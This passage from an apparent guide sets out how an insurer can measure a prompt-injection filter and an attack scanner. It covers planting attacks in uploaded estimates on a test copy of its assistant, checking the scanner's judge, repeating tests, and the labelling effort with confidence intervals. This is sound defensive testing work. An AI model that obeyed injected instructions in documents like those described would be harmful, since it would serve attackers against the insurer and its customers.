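4. **Measure the better filter.** The insurer collects 1,000 harmless documents from its own system, uses 500 to set the threshold and tests the filter on the other 500. It then uploads 100 estimates with planted attacks through the normal route, on a test copy of the assistant, and counts how many the filter catches. The attacks should be of many kinds, because 100 rewordings of one attack would be little better than a single example.
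5. **Check the scanner's judge.** If the scanner reports 140 successes in 1,000 attempts, staff read all 140 replies and a random 200 of the remaining 860. They should also run the scanner on a copy of the assistant with its protections turned off. If the scanner finds nothing there, a clean result on the real assistant means very little.
6. **Repeat the test.** The AI Exchange advises running attacks several times with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and again before each deployment. The insurer should record how often each attack works, not just whether it passed or failed.

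The labelled examples for steps 4 and 5 would cost roughly this much:

| Purpose | Examples to label | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Set the filter's threshold | 500 harmless documents | About five false alarms at a 1% rate |
| Measure its false alarms | 500 harmless documents | If it flags 5, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.3% |
| Measure its detection | 100 planted attacks | If it catches 80, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87% |
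| Find the scanner's false alarms | 140 reported successes | All of them, apart from errors by the readers |
| Estimate what the scanner missed | 200 reported failures | If none is a real success, probably fewer than 13 of the 860 are |

That is 1,440 examples, or 24 hours of work at one minute each. Two people should label some of the same replies, since they may disagree about what counts as a successful attack. A small company could start with 300 harmless documents and 50 attacks. If the filter flags none of the 300, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%. With only 50 attacks, the company can tell a good filter from a poor one but can't rank two good ones.
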